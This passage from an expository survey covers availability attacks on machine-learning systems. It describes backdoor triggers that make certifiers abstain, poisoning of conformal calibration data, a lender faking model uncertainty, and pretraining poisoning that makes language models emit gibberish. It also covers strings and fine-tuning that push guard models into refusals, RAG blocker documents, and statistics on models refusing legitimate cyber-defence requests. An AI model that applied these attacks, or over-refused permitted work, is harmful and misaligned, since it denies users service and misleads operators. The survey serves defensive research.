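ALOE scored 91% under attack in the earlier test but 36% here, so its original score is mainly of historical interest. HALO is clearly better, but it loses some performance when there is no attack. Its AUROC is about 5 points below that of outlier exposure, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 84.2%. An ordinary ResNet-18, the network HALO uses, reached 95% in Lu and colleagues' poisoning experiments. The training methods differed, so the 11-point gap is only a rough estimate of how much accuracy HALO loses.

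An attacker who can't see inside the model would do less damage than one with full access. In one of the harder tests, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, a black-box attack on both familiar and unfamiliar images lowered HALO's AUROC from 86% to 69%. An attacker with full access could lower it to about 45%.

HALO's performance varies widely with the task. On German traffic signs, with pictures of textures as the outliers, its AUROC was still 94% when the attacker altered both the normal images and the outliers. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, no method reached an AUROC of 50% under the same conditions. Lyons Keenan and colleagues point out that a detector that flagged every input would score 50%. HALO's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also only about 60%. The number of classes doesn't seem to be the main reason for these poor results, since HALO did only slightly better when the researchers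 kept 25 of the 100 classes. They suspect that the size or variety of the dataset matters more.

Hossein Mirzaei and Mackenzie Mathis reported much better results for AROS at a conference in 2025. AROS is designed so that a slightly altered input drifts back towards the state that the unaltered one would have reached inside the network. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, they reported an AUROC under attack of 80%, up from 38% for earlier methods. This would be a large advance, but AROS relies on neural ordinary differential equations, and earlier networks of this type seemed robust partly because they made gradients hard for an attacker to follow. Attacks that didn't rely on those gradients did more damage. I would therefore want to see independent attacks on AROS before treating the problem as largely solved.

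### Does adversarial training cure overconfidence?

Adversarial training seems to make networks less confident in their mistakes, even on ordinary images. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with normally trained versions of the same designs. They measured overconfidence as a network's average confidence when it is wrong, which was consistently lower in the adversarially trained networks.

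Grabinski and colleagues also report an average ECE on unaltered CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.67 for the ordinary ones. The second figure is too high to be an ECE in the usual sense and looks more like the average confidence in wrong answers. If a network is right 95% of the time and has an average confidence of 98%, its wrong answers can add at most 0.05 to the ECE and its right answers at most 0.02, for a total of 0.07. Obadinma and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 had an ECE of 0.052 on the harder CIFAR-100. The comparison is therefore better evidence about overconfidence than about calibration. Grabinski and colleagues say that adversarially trained networks are not always better calibrated on unaltered data.

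Lower confidence doesn't necessarily make a confidence threshold work better. On unaltered images, adversarially trained and standard networks were about equally good at giving their wrong answers lower confidence than their right ones. The adversarially trained networks did clearly better against white-box attacks of the kind they had trained on, but their advantage was much smaller against an unfamiliar black-box attack. Some of the networks were less confident about everything, including their correct answers.

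How much accuracy a network loses depends on how large an alteration it learns to resist. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adversarial training against changes of 1 in 255 lowered accuracy by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.7 on CIFAR-100. Obadinma and colleagues' network lost about nine points on CIFAR-100. If the insurer only wanted to stop its model from being overconfident about ordinary letters, temperature scaling would do that without lowering accuracy.

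## Forcing a cautious model to abstain

A developer who can't trust a network's confidence can let it abstain on doubtful inputs and pass them to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler rule. The insurer's 95% threshold works this way, as does an out-of-distribution detector. This protects users only if the fallback can handle the inputs it receives. An attacker who makes the model abstain on nearly everything takes it out of service without causing any wrong answers.

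Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and fallback load is the number it passes on. If a model receives *N* requests a day and abstains on a share *a* of them, its coverage is 1 − *a* and its fallback load is *aN*. With 10,000 requests a day, the model passes 500 to people if it abstains on 5% of them, and 9,600 if an attack raises that share to 96%. If one person can handle 100 requests a day, the company needs five people normally and 96 during the attack.

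Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, distinguish two ways in which this hurts. If the fallback is cheap but worse than the model, the quality of decisions falls:

average utility = (1 − *a*) × (utility of the model) + *a* × (utility of the fallback)

For example, if the model is right 95% of the time and a simple rule 70% of the time, the system is right 94% of the time at an abstention rate of 5%, and 71% at a rate of 96%. If the fallback is good but expensive, costs rise instead:

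average cost = (cost of the model) + *a* × (cost of the fallback)

The model runs on every input, including those it passes to a person. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person takes roughly a thousand times as long as a model. If the model takes 1 unit of time and the person 1,000, the average time per input rises from 51 units when the model abstains on 5% of inputs to 961 when it abstains on 96%. Neither formula accounts for a fallback that runs out of capacity, at which point requests pile up.

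### What a certifier checks

Lorenz and colleagues attacked systems that abstain unless a robustness certifier approves the prediction. A certifier is a program that tries to prove that no small alteration to an input would change the network's answer. For an image *x* and a limit ε on the change to each pixel, it has to show that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every image *x*′ whose pixels all lie within ε of those in *x*

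An exact check takes too long for large networks, so practical certifiers work through the network layer by layer and calculate lower and upper limits for each class's score over all permitted alterations. A prediction passes if the chosen class's lower limit is above the upper limit of every other class.

Suppose a network gives an image a score of 8 for the digit 3 and a score of 2 for the digit 5. The system calculates limits on how far alterations to the image could move each score. If the limits are 6 to 10 for the first score and 0 to 4 for the second, they don't overlap and the system accepts the prediction. If they are 3 to 13 and −3 to 7, they overlap and the system abstains. The limits are conservative, so even when they overlap, the network may be right and there may be no alteration that would fool it.

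Certified robustness is the share of a model's predictions that pass the certifier's check. It measures stability, so a prediction can pass and still be wrong. Some developers run the certifier only on test data before release. Others run it on every input the deployed model receives, and the model abstains whenever the check fails.

### A trigger that makes certification fail

The trigger in these experiments was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in the corner of an image. In the poisoning version, the attackers copied ordinary images, put the square on each copy, labeled the copies at random, and added enough of them to the training set to equal 1% of the clean data.

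Random labels did almost nothing in the label-flipping experiments, because the right label was still the most common. But every training image that contains the square has a random label, so no digit is more common than another among those images. The network minimises its loss on them by giving all ten digits about the same probability, and therefore nearly equal scores. The certifier's limits then overlap, so it can't approve the prediction. Ordinary images don't contain the square, so the network can learn this without changing how it treats them, and the attacker needs very little poison.

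The table shows the results on MNIST, with ε at 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracy figures are averages over five networks.

| Victim's training method | Clean images certified (before, after) | Images with the trigger certified (before, after) | Accuracy with the trigger (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5%, 86.6% | 88.3%, 15.6% | 29.3% |
| Adversarial | 92.1%, 91.5% | 92.3%, 15.7% | 30.9% |
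| Designed for certification | 97.3%, 97.2% | 97.2%, 33.8% | 8.8% |

Accuracy on clean images stayed above 98%, so a developer who tested the poisoned network before release would have seen nothing unusual.

According to the paper's abstract, 1% poisoned data can reduce certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, but in the detailed results that drop comes from a different version of the attack, in which the attacker trains the network and supplies it to the victim. The largest drop from 1% poison was about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%. That test apparently repeated the one in the first row of the table, so the effect varies by at least 12 points between runs. Poison equal to 0.5% of the clean data reduced certified robustness to 8.9%.

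An attacker who trains the network can aim at the certifier directly by adding this term to the loss on images with the trigger:

max(0, the smallest margin by which the right class's lower limit exceeds a rival's upper limit)

The term reaches zero as soon as the limits touch, which is when certification fails. The researchers also trained the network to classify these images correctly. It classified 98.6% of them correctly, but the certifier approved none at ε = 0.05, compared with 94.8% without the attack. Even someone who found the trigger and tested the network's accuracy on images containing it would see no problem.

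The poisoning version failed to force abstention in one case. When the victim had used training designed for certification, the certifier still approved 94% of triggered images at ε = 0.05, but the networks classified fewer than one in ten triggered images correctly. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this kind of training rewards stability so strongly that the network settles on an arbitrary label. The system would then act on wrong answers that had passed the check, which is arguably worse than abstaining.

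The attack also worked on German traffic signs, where it reduced the certified share of triggered images from 83% to 41% for a network trained for certification. A larger network, with six convolutional layers, certified 20% of clean images and 10% of triggered ones at the same ε. That network would send four in five images to the fallback even without an attack. Certifying every input was therefore impractical even for moderately sized networks, which limited how many real systems the attack could threaten.

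Anyone can make a cautious model abstain on their own inputs, for instance by submitting blurred pictures, but a planted trigger lets an attacker make it abstain on other people's inputs. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans new apps for malware and sends uncertified ones to human reviewers. If the attacker hides the trigger in a popular code library, updates from many innocent developers will end up in the reviewers' queue.

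The researchers adapted three existing defences against planted triggers. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and then retrains the network. With 75% of the neurons in one layer removed, it raised the certified share of triggered images from 15.6% to 38%, still far below the 91% for clean images. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that sends every image to the same label, and a third method looks for a trigger that raises some classes' scores much more than others. Neither detected the attack, since the trigger doesn't favour any class. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the fallback must be able to handle the system's full load. For the company with 10,000 requests a day, that would mean keeping a hundred reviewers available in case of an attack.

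### When the attack is easy to notice

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) tested a monitor for AI agents that schedule engine maintenance. The monitor refers a decision to a person if the engine's predicted remaining life contradicts its recent history. Manipulated sensor data forced the monitor to abstain on 96% of queries.

The researchers reply that forced abstention is "loud" because it alerts the operator to the attack, whereas an attack that quietly cancelled a repair could destroy an engine. They are right that forced abstention is the lesser harm, and an operator could hardly miss it, because the monitor normally abstained on only about 3% of readings. But noticing the attack doesn't restore the service. In their cost model, the labour cost of referrals rose from $3.60 to $43 per decision. An operator who switched the monitor off to save money would let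 through the attacks it was meant to stop.

An attacker could also aim for a smaller increase. Raising the abstention rate from 3% to 10% would more than triple the reviewers' work, but it might not stand out on any one engine, because about one in ten unattacked engines already had a rate above 7.6%. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest watching the rate across the whole fleet and limiting referrals from each engine, but they tested neither.

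### Answer sets too large to use

Conformal prediction is a less drastic way for a model to express doubt. The model returns a set of possible answers, and a larger set means more uncertainty. The developer sets aside some labelled calibration examples and records the probability that the model gives to the right label of each. For a 90% guarantee, the developer finds the value τ that about 90% of these probabilities reach, with a small correction for the size of the sample. The answer set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least τ. If new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples, the set will contain the right label at least 90% of the time. (Statisticians call this percentage "coverage" too, but it is unrelated to the share of inputs that a model answers.)

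Suppose τ is 0.2, and the insurer's model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to three possible types for a letter. The answer set contains the first two, and an employee can easily choose between them. A set of all 100 types would not help the employee, but it would satisfy the guarantee because it must contain the right type. An attacker can therefore make the sets useless without breaking the guarantee.

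An obvious attack is to add mislabelled examples to the calibration data. The model will give these wrong labels probabilities near zero, so once the examples make up more than 10% of the calibration data, τ also falls to nearly zero and every prediction set contains almost every label.

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026), in *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination*, calculated the worst case for models that predict a number and give an interval around it. Let α be the permitted miss rate and δ the poisoned share of the calibration data. With clean data, the interval extends far enough on each side to include a share 1 − α of the model's errors. With poison, the attacker can stretch it until it includes a share

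(1 − α) / (1 − δ)

of the clean errors. When δ reaches α, this fraction reaches 1 and the interval can be as wide as the attacker likes. If the errors follow a normal distribution and α is 10%, then 5% poison can widen the interval by 18% and 9% poison by 55%, but 10% poison can widen it without limit. A stricter guarantee is therefore easier to ruin. If a hospital wants the right value inside the interval 99% of the time, 1% poison is enough, or ten examples in a calibration set of 1,000.

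Poisoned training data can also enlarge the answer sets. The poison in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) does this for chosen inputs, while keeping the model's top answer correct and the right label in the set. The attacker doesn't need to see the victim's model, but does need similar data to train a substitute. Li and colleagues report that this manipulated the sets more effectively than poison designed to cause wrong answers, and that existing defences didn't stop it. Because it affects only chosen inputs, it resembles the focused attack on SpamBayes more than the dictionary attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an attack on trained models that doesn't require knowing τ. It alters an input so that more wrong labels score above the right one.

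Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, limit the attacker's influence by voting. In one test on CIFAR-10, they divided 1,000 calibration images into 22 parts and built a separate answer set from each. Under their rule for a 90% guarantee, a label enters the final set only if at least 18 of the 22 sets contain it. Each poisoned image can affect only one part, so 15 of them can add an unwanted label to at most 15 sets. With that much poison, the researchers could prove that more than 87% of the final sets would not grow. Removing a label takes fewer poisoned images, because a label that all 22 sets contain drops out once five of them lose it. The protection cost almost nothing in normal use, with an average of 0.94 labels per set. (Some sets were empty.)

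Protecting against poisoned training data had much greater drawbacks. Scholten and Günnemann trained 100 networks on separate parts of the data and counted their votes for each label. Even with no attack, the average set contained 3.18 of the ten labels, so users would often have to choose among several answers. With four poisoned training images, they could guarantee for only 34% of the sets that no label would disappear.

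Other robust versions of conformal prediction protect against different attackers. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski) covers both altered inputs and altered calibration data, and *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) covers dishonest participants in federated learning. Scholten and Günnemann point out that both certify only that the set will contain the right label often enough. Availability also requires a limit on the set's size. EnCP (Yuxin Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses partitions and voting to defend against poisoning of either the training or the calibration data. In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian (2025) found that adversarial training produces smaller sets that remain informative.

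### False uncertainty from the model's owner

The owner of a model can also force it to abstain. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) imagine a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for this group and sends them to a slow, demanding review, so many give up and regulators see few rejections.

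Their attack, Mirage, retrains the model with the usual loss for everyone outside the group. For people in the group, it trains the model towards these probabilities:

right label: *b* + (1 − *b*)/*K*

each other label: (1 − *b*)/*K*

where *K* is the number of classes and *b* is a small bias towards the right answer. For a model that predicts whether a borrower will repay, with *b* at 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%. The right answer still comes first, but a lender that required 70% confidence would abstain.

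The researchers tried this on credit data. They targeted people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of applicants. The model's accuracy stayed at about 94% for this group and 92% overall, so an audit of accuracy would show nothing wrong, and the lender could still use the correct predictions privately. Mirage works on people's unaltered applications, unlike the attack by Lorenz and colleagues, in which an outsider has to plant a trigger and put it in the input.

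Confidential Guardian, the proposed check, tests for poor calibration, such as 60% confidence with 94% accuracy. An auditor supplies a reference dataset, sorts the model's predictions into bins by confidence, and fails the model if accuracy and confidence differ too much in any bin. Checking each bin is important because a small group has little effect on the average. In the credit test, the gap in the targeted bin was 11 percentage points, much less than the 34 points between 94% and 60%, probably because genuinely borderline applicants fell into the same bin. A dishonest lender might exploit this by choosing a confidence level that many borderline applicants share.

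One result in the paper makes expected calibration error, which is an average, look more sensitive than it is. The error rose from 0.066 to 0.182 when the researchers suppressed confidence on pictures of willows, which made up 1% of an image collection. Changing the confidence of 1% of predictions can add at most 0.02, so something besides the willows must have changed.

The lender might refuse to reveal its model, or show the auditor a different one. Confidential Guardian therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The lender commits to one model and proves that the confidence scores came from it and that every bin passed. The proof took 0.42 seconds per record for the credit model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 records. For a larger network that estimates age from photographs, the researchers put the time at 333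 seconds per photograph, so 1,000 would take almost four days.

The check works only if the reference data includes enough people from the targeted group, so the auditor has to anticipate whom the lender might want to exclude. Honestly trained models are often miscalibrated too, and Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. The audit also can't detect a lender that reports honest confidence scores but treats some applicants unfairly once they reach the review.

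### Abstaining on injected inputs only

Ideally, a model would abstain on an attacker's inputs and answer the genuine ones, but the inputs aren't labeled as one or the other. Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty (2023) studied how close a learner can come to this ideal. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) explains their results and corrects some of the proofs.

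Inputs arrive one at a time. The learner answers 0, answers 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label. Genuine inputs are independent draws from one distribution, but in any round the attacker can substitute an input of their own. There is no limit on how often they do this, though they can't falsify the labels. The learner's total error is

(wrong answers on any input) + (abstentions on genuine inputs)

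Abstaining on an injected input is free, since otherwise the attacker could run up the error without limit.

A simple case shows how a learner can succeed. Suppose each input is a number, and its label is 1 if it is at or above some unknown cutoff. The learner remembers the highest number labelled 0 and the lowest labelled 1, abstains on anything between them, and answers everything else. It never gives a wrong answer. A genuine input can fall in the gap only if it is closer to the cutoff than every earlier genuine input on the same side. Of the first *t* genuine inputs, at most two are the closest on their sides, and the latest is no more likely than any other to be one of them. The chance of abstaining on it is therefore at most 2/*t*, and the expected number of abstentions over *T* genuine inputs is at most

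2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*T*)

For 10,000 genuine inputs, this is about 20. Injected inputs can't make it worse, because they have correct labels and can only narrow the gap. If the learner had to answer every time, an attacker could keep injecting inputs from the middle of the gap and make it guess wrong about half the time.

More complicated rules are harder to learn this way because the region of doubt may shrink much more slowly. Goel and colleagues' most general result for such rules assumes that the learner knows the distribution of genuine inputs. Heinzler extends the cutoff case to labels that are sometimes wrong by chance. One label is then not enough to tell which side of the cutoff an input is on, so the learner needs more evidence before narrowing the gap.

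Not penalizing abstention on injected inputs makes sense for a service that can decline to answer. It doesn't fit a system that refers every abstention to a person, who takes as long over an injected input as over a genuine one. If an attacker placed 9,000 inputs in the gap, none would count as an error under the theory, but the staff would have 9,000 extra cases to read. The learner also needs the correct label after every input, which in practice may have to come from the same staff.

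## Language models: gibberish, refusals and blocked answers

Attackers can force a chatbot to refuse a request, which is a form of abstention. They can also plant a phrase that makes a language model write gibberish, or publish a document that stops an assistant from answering a question.

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses much smaller datasets to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who can publish a web page has some chance of getting text into the pretraining data.

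### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on poisoned pretraining, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. The smallest model was therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion.

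They then scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, with three random starts for each setting and extra runs that halved or doubled the clean text for the two smaller model sizes.

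The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

*N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives token *i* based on the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and judged that a rise in perplexity of more than 50 made the text noticeably worse. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size when the attack used 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

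The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the data. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but worked about equally well on both. A likely reason is that clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it doesn't counteract the poison. The white square that made certification fail had the same advantage, but unlearnable images don't. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

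The same pattern appeared when they continued training Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour. They did not test whether the gibberish would survive post-training. In a 2024 study led by Yiming Zhang, similar behaviour survived post-training in models with up to 7 billion weights, but the attacker controlled a much larger share of the training data, 0.1%.

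Later work extends the result without really replicating it. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of models with up to 24 billion weights that switch language after a trigger. The two larger models did so more than 98% of the time, but their developers used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, about a hundred times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for a more complicated planted behaviour, 250 documents had no effect after full post-training, although poisoning 0.1% of the data did. Therefore, 250 documents isn't a general threshold for poisoning language models.

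### When does a trigger take the service away?

Souly and colleagues call their attack denial of service, but it works only when the trigger appears in a prompt. An attacker who types the trigger into a chatbot spoils only their own conversation. Other people lose the service if the trigger gets into their prompts, for instance if the attacker hides it in a web page that an assistant reads for them, or in a template that a company's software adds to every request.

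The attacker could also choose a phrase that people already use, such as the name of a competitor's product. If one request in 10,000 mentions the product, average performance will hardly change, but the model will be useless to everyone who asks about that product.

A familiar phrase would probably require more poisoned documents, since the model also learns from ordinary web pages to continue it sensibly. Common words also required more poison than rare ones in the SpamBayes attack. The 250-document result therefore applies most clearly to rare triggers, which are also the least likely to appear in a stranger's prompt.

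### Damage without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to get worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text, so the poisoning rate matters again. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of language models with and without poison and measured how much the poison raised perplexity on clean text. The relative increase Δ roughly followed a power law:

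Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length.

That is surprising, because a simple argument implies that *a* should be 2. If training responds smoothly to poison, a small share ε moves the weights by an amount proportional to ε. A well-trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small move raises the loss in proportion to the square of the move. Cutting the poison to a tenth would then cut the damage to a hundredth.

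Halder and colleagues explain the discrepancy with a model in which rare examples carry useful information and the learner limits the influence of extreme ones with a cutoff τ. The cutoff costs the learner some genuine information, which causes an error of about τ^(−β). It also lets the poison shift the result by about ετ^γ. (β and γ are positive numbers that depend on the data and the attack.) Raising the cutoff reduces the first error and increases the second. The best compromise is roughly where they are equal, at τ = ε^(−1/(β + γ)), and each error is then ε^(β/(β + γ)). Since the loss grows with the square of the error,

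*a* = 2β/(β + γ)

This is always less than 2. If β and γ are equal, *a* is 1, and cutting the poison to a tenth cuts the damage only to a tenth. The learner faces the same dilemma as the company whose outlier filter deleted its Welsh emails. Halder and colleagues worked this out for a simplified form of regression, and they hypothesize that it extends to language models.

A small amount of poison would do little damage even if the exponent were unusually low. In the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. With *a* = 0.5 and *C* = 1, that share of poison would raise perplexity on clean text by about 0.13%, which no user would notice.

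### How much poison reaches the training data

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents straight into the training set, but an outsider has to get them past a web crawler and several filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for comments on web pages. They simulated the comments on stored copies of pages, so as not to harm real sites, and multiplied three probabilities:

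0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 3.4% of crawled pages had comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. At these rates, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data.

The estimate may overstate what an attacker could do. In a larger count of pages with comments, only about 23% let people post without an account. The simulated comments also averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect than 250 of those documents.

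Some developers now have a language model rewrite web text in better prose before training, and gibberish is especially unlikely to survive this. When Graf and colleagues tested it, gibberish remained in 1.2% of the poisoned documents, while claims that one company was better than its rival remained in 65%. If a developer rewrote all of its training data, the attacker would have to try roughly 16 million pages instead of 190,000. Rewriting a whole training set is expensive, and the developer pays for it even if nobody has poisoned the data.

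### Refusals as false positives

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and many also use a guard model, a separate classifier that labels each request safe or unsafe. Both filter requests, so refusing a harmless one is a false positive, or Type I error.

False refusals are common in some fields even when nobody is attacking the model. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every refusal was therefore a false positive. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall: 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

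The refusals mainly involved work that requires discussing attacks. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help securing a system and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, but no requests about reading logs. They refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.7 times as often as other requests.

Students who said they had permission got more refusals (21.8%) than those who didn't (11.6%). Campbell and colleagues suspect the models have learned to associate such statements with people trying to trick them. When the researchers removed the statements, the refusal rate for the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, because they reworded only refused requests, a few of which might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. They also counted vague or watered-down help as refusal, and identified it by matching phrases in the answers. Even so, a defender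 has little time to rephrase a question during an intrusion, and an automated agent may not try.

### Making a guard model refuse everything

In *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) set out to cause such errors. In one attack, they added a short piece of text to harmless requests so that the guard model would label them unsafe. To find this text, they started with a request that the guard model already rejected, then repeatedly replaced or deleted parts of it. They kept the changes that made the text shorter and less obviously harmful while still causing refusals. The final text was often about 30 characters long and made little sense to a person.

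In another attack, they fine-tuned a model, training it further on a small dataset of harmless questions followed by refusals. One version taught it to refuse only when the request contained an innocuous-looking trigger sentence. The table gives the share of harmless requests refused when the inserted text came at the end.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
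|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text, optimised using the model's weights | The weights and the victim's requests | 97–99% | – | – |
| Inserted text, found by trial and error | The model's answers and the victim's requests | 85% | 53% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples | The fine-tuning data | – | 57% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning on 20 examples with a trigger | The fine-tuning data and the victim's requests | – | 78% | 13% |

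Anyone can download the weights of Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, so the hard part of the first attack is getting the text into other people's requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploiting a flaw in the victim's software or tricking the victim into installing a malicious prompt template. An attacker with that much access could presumably break the software more simply, but refusals look like ordinary overcaution, so the victim may blame the model's developer.

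The 78% comes from the version with a trigger, although the paper's introduction describes it as universal refusal. That version requires the attacker to control the requests as well as the training data. Without a trigger, 57% of GPT-3.5's users would get refusals on everyday requests, and any provider who tested the model would notice.

GPT-4o resisted all these attacks much better than GPT-3.5. Text optimised against Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of requests. The researchers attribute this resistance to better reasoning but did not test that explanation. Later versions of Llama Guard, by contrast, were more vulnerable than earlier ones. When the researchers banned openly toxic words and put the text at a random position, the attack succeeded against 39% of requests on the first Llama Guard, 65% on the second and 82% on the third. Meta's developers may have made the later versions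 more sensitive to harmful content without testing for induced false positives. None of these models is recent, so the results are weak evidence about the guards that companies use now.

The two defences the researchers tried were worse than having no guard model. One randomly altered each request before the guard model processed it, and the other added text designed to counteract the attack. Both reduced the attack's success, but with either defence, the guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones even when there was no attack. Out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 of them harmful, such a guard would stop fewer than 300 harmful requests and more than 9,900 harmless ones.

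### Documents that block an answer

Many assistants look up documents before they answer, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. The system converts the question and every stored document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then gives a language model the few documents closest to the question and instructs it to answer from them. If outsiders can add documents, such as reviews or forum posts, they can influence the answer.

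Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single planted document can stop a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system from answering a chosen question. This "blocker document" has two parts. The first repeats the question, which places the document very close to it in embedding space. The system retrieved blockers for their target questions more than 97% of the time and never for unrelated questions. The second part makes the model say that it lacks information or that answering would be unsafe.

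The researchers compared three ways to write the second part: a direct instruction to ignore the other documents, a passage written by another language model, and an automated search. The search starts with meaningless text and repeatedly tries replacing one token. It submits the target question to the system each time and keeps the replacement that moves the answer closest to a refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which language model the system uses or see the other documents. However, the attacker must be able to edit the planted document many times and must know the exact wording of the question. An attacker can predict the wording when, for example, a company uses the assistant to fill in a standard form.

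A business could use this attack to keep bad reviews out of an assistant's summaries. Shafran and colleagues argue that a refusal is harder to expose than a false answer, because there is nothing to fact-check and language models often refuse anyway. Each document blocks one question, so disabling a whole help desk would take a document for every common question. This makes the attack closer to the focused attack on SpamBayes than to the dictionary attack. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on safety tests tended to be easier to block, which would fit if the attack exploits their caution.

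Newer models resist the original attack better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, tested several methods on questions from a public collection called Natural Questions. The table shows how often each method caused a refusal, before and after the system removed documents that a prompt-injection filter flagged. (Prompt injection means hiding instructions to a model in material that it reads.)

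| Method | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated search (Shafran and colleagues) | 63.7%, 5.8% | 27.6%, 5.7% | 21.5%, 5.0% |
| Explicit instructions (MutedRAG) | 74.8%, 12.2% | 11.4%, 4.9% | 5.6%, 0.0% |
| Plausible false text (PoisonedRAG) | 45.6%, 40.1% | 48.8%, 30.2% | 42.8%, 28.7% |

The filter stops most of the first two attacks because strange strings and direct orders are easy to recognise. It is much less effective against PoisonedRAG, which other researchers designed to plant wrong answers, because the attack's documents read like normal text.

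Li and colleagues exploit that weakness with an attack called TabooRAG. The attacker writes a document with an invented context that makes answering the question seem dangerous or improper, such as a legal order protecting the information. Different developers train their models to refuse similar kinds of request, so a document that works on the attacker's own model often works on one the attacker has never queried. Across nine models and three datasets, the attack's success rate after filtering was 67% higher than the average for the best earlier method in each setting (a relative increase, which would take a rate of 30% to 50%, for example).

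*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) describes planted documents that lead an assistant to give fluent but uninformative answers instead of refusing. An operator who counted refusals would see nothing wrong, although users would be no better off than if the assistant had refused.

Shafran and colleagues evaluated several defences:

- **Perplexity filters** discard documents that a language model finds unpredictable. They suit strings found by automated search, but the planted documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* evade them.
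- **Paraphrasing** the question or the documents can break an attack that depends on exact wording. The same later attack also resists paraphrased questions.
- **Retrieving more documents** gives the model more genuine material to set against the planted one, at the price of more computation on every question.
- **Training the model to ignore instructions in documents** addresses prompt injection, but a blocker need not contain any instructions.

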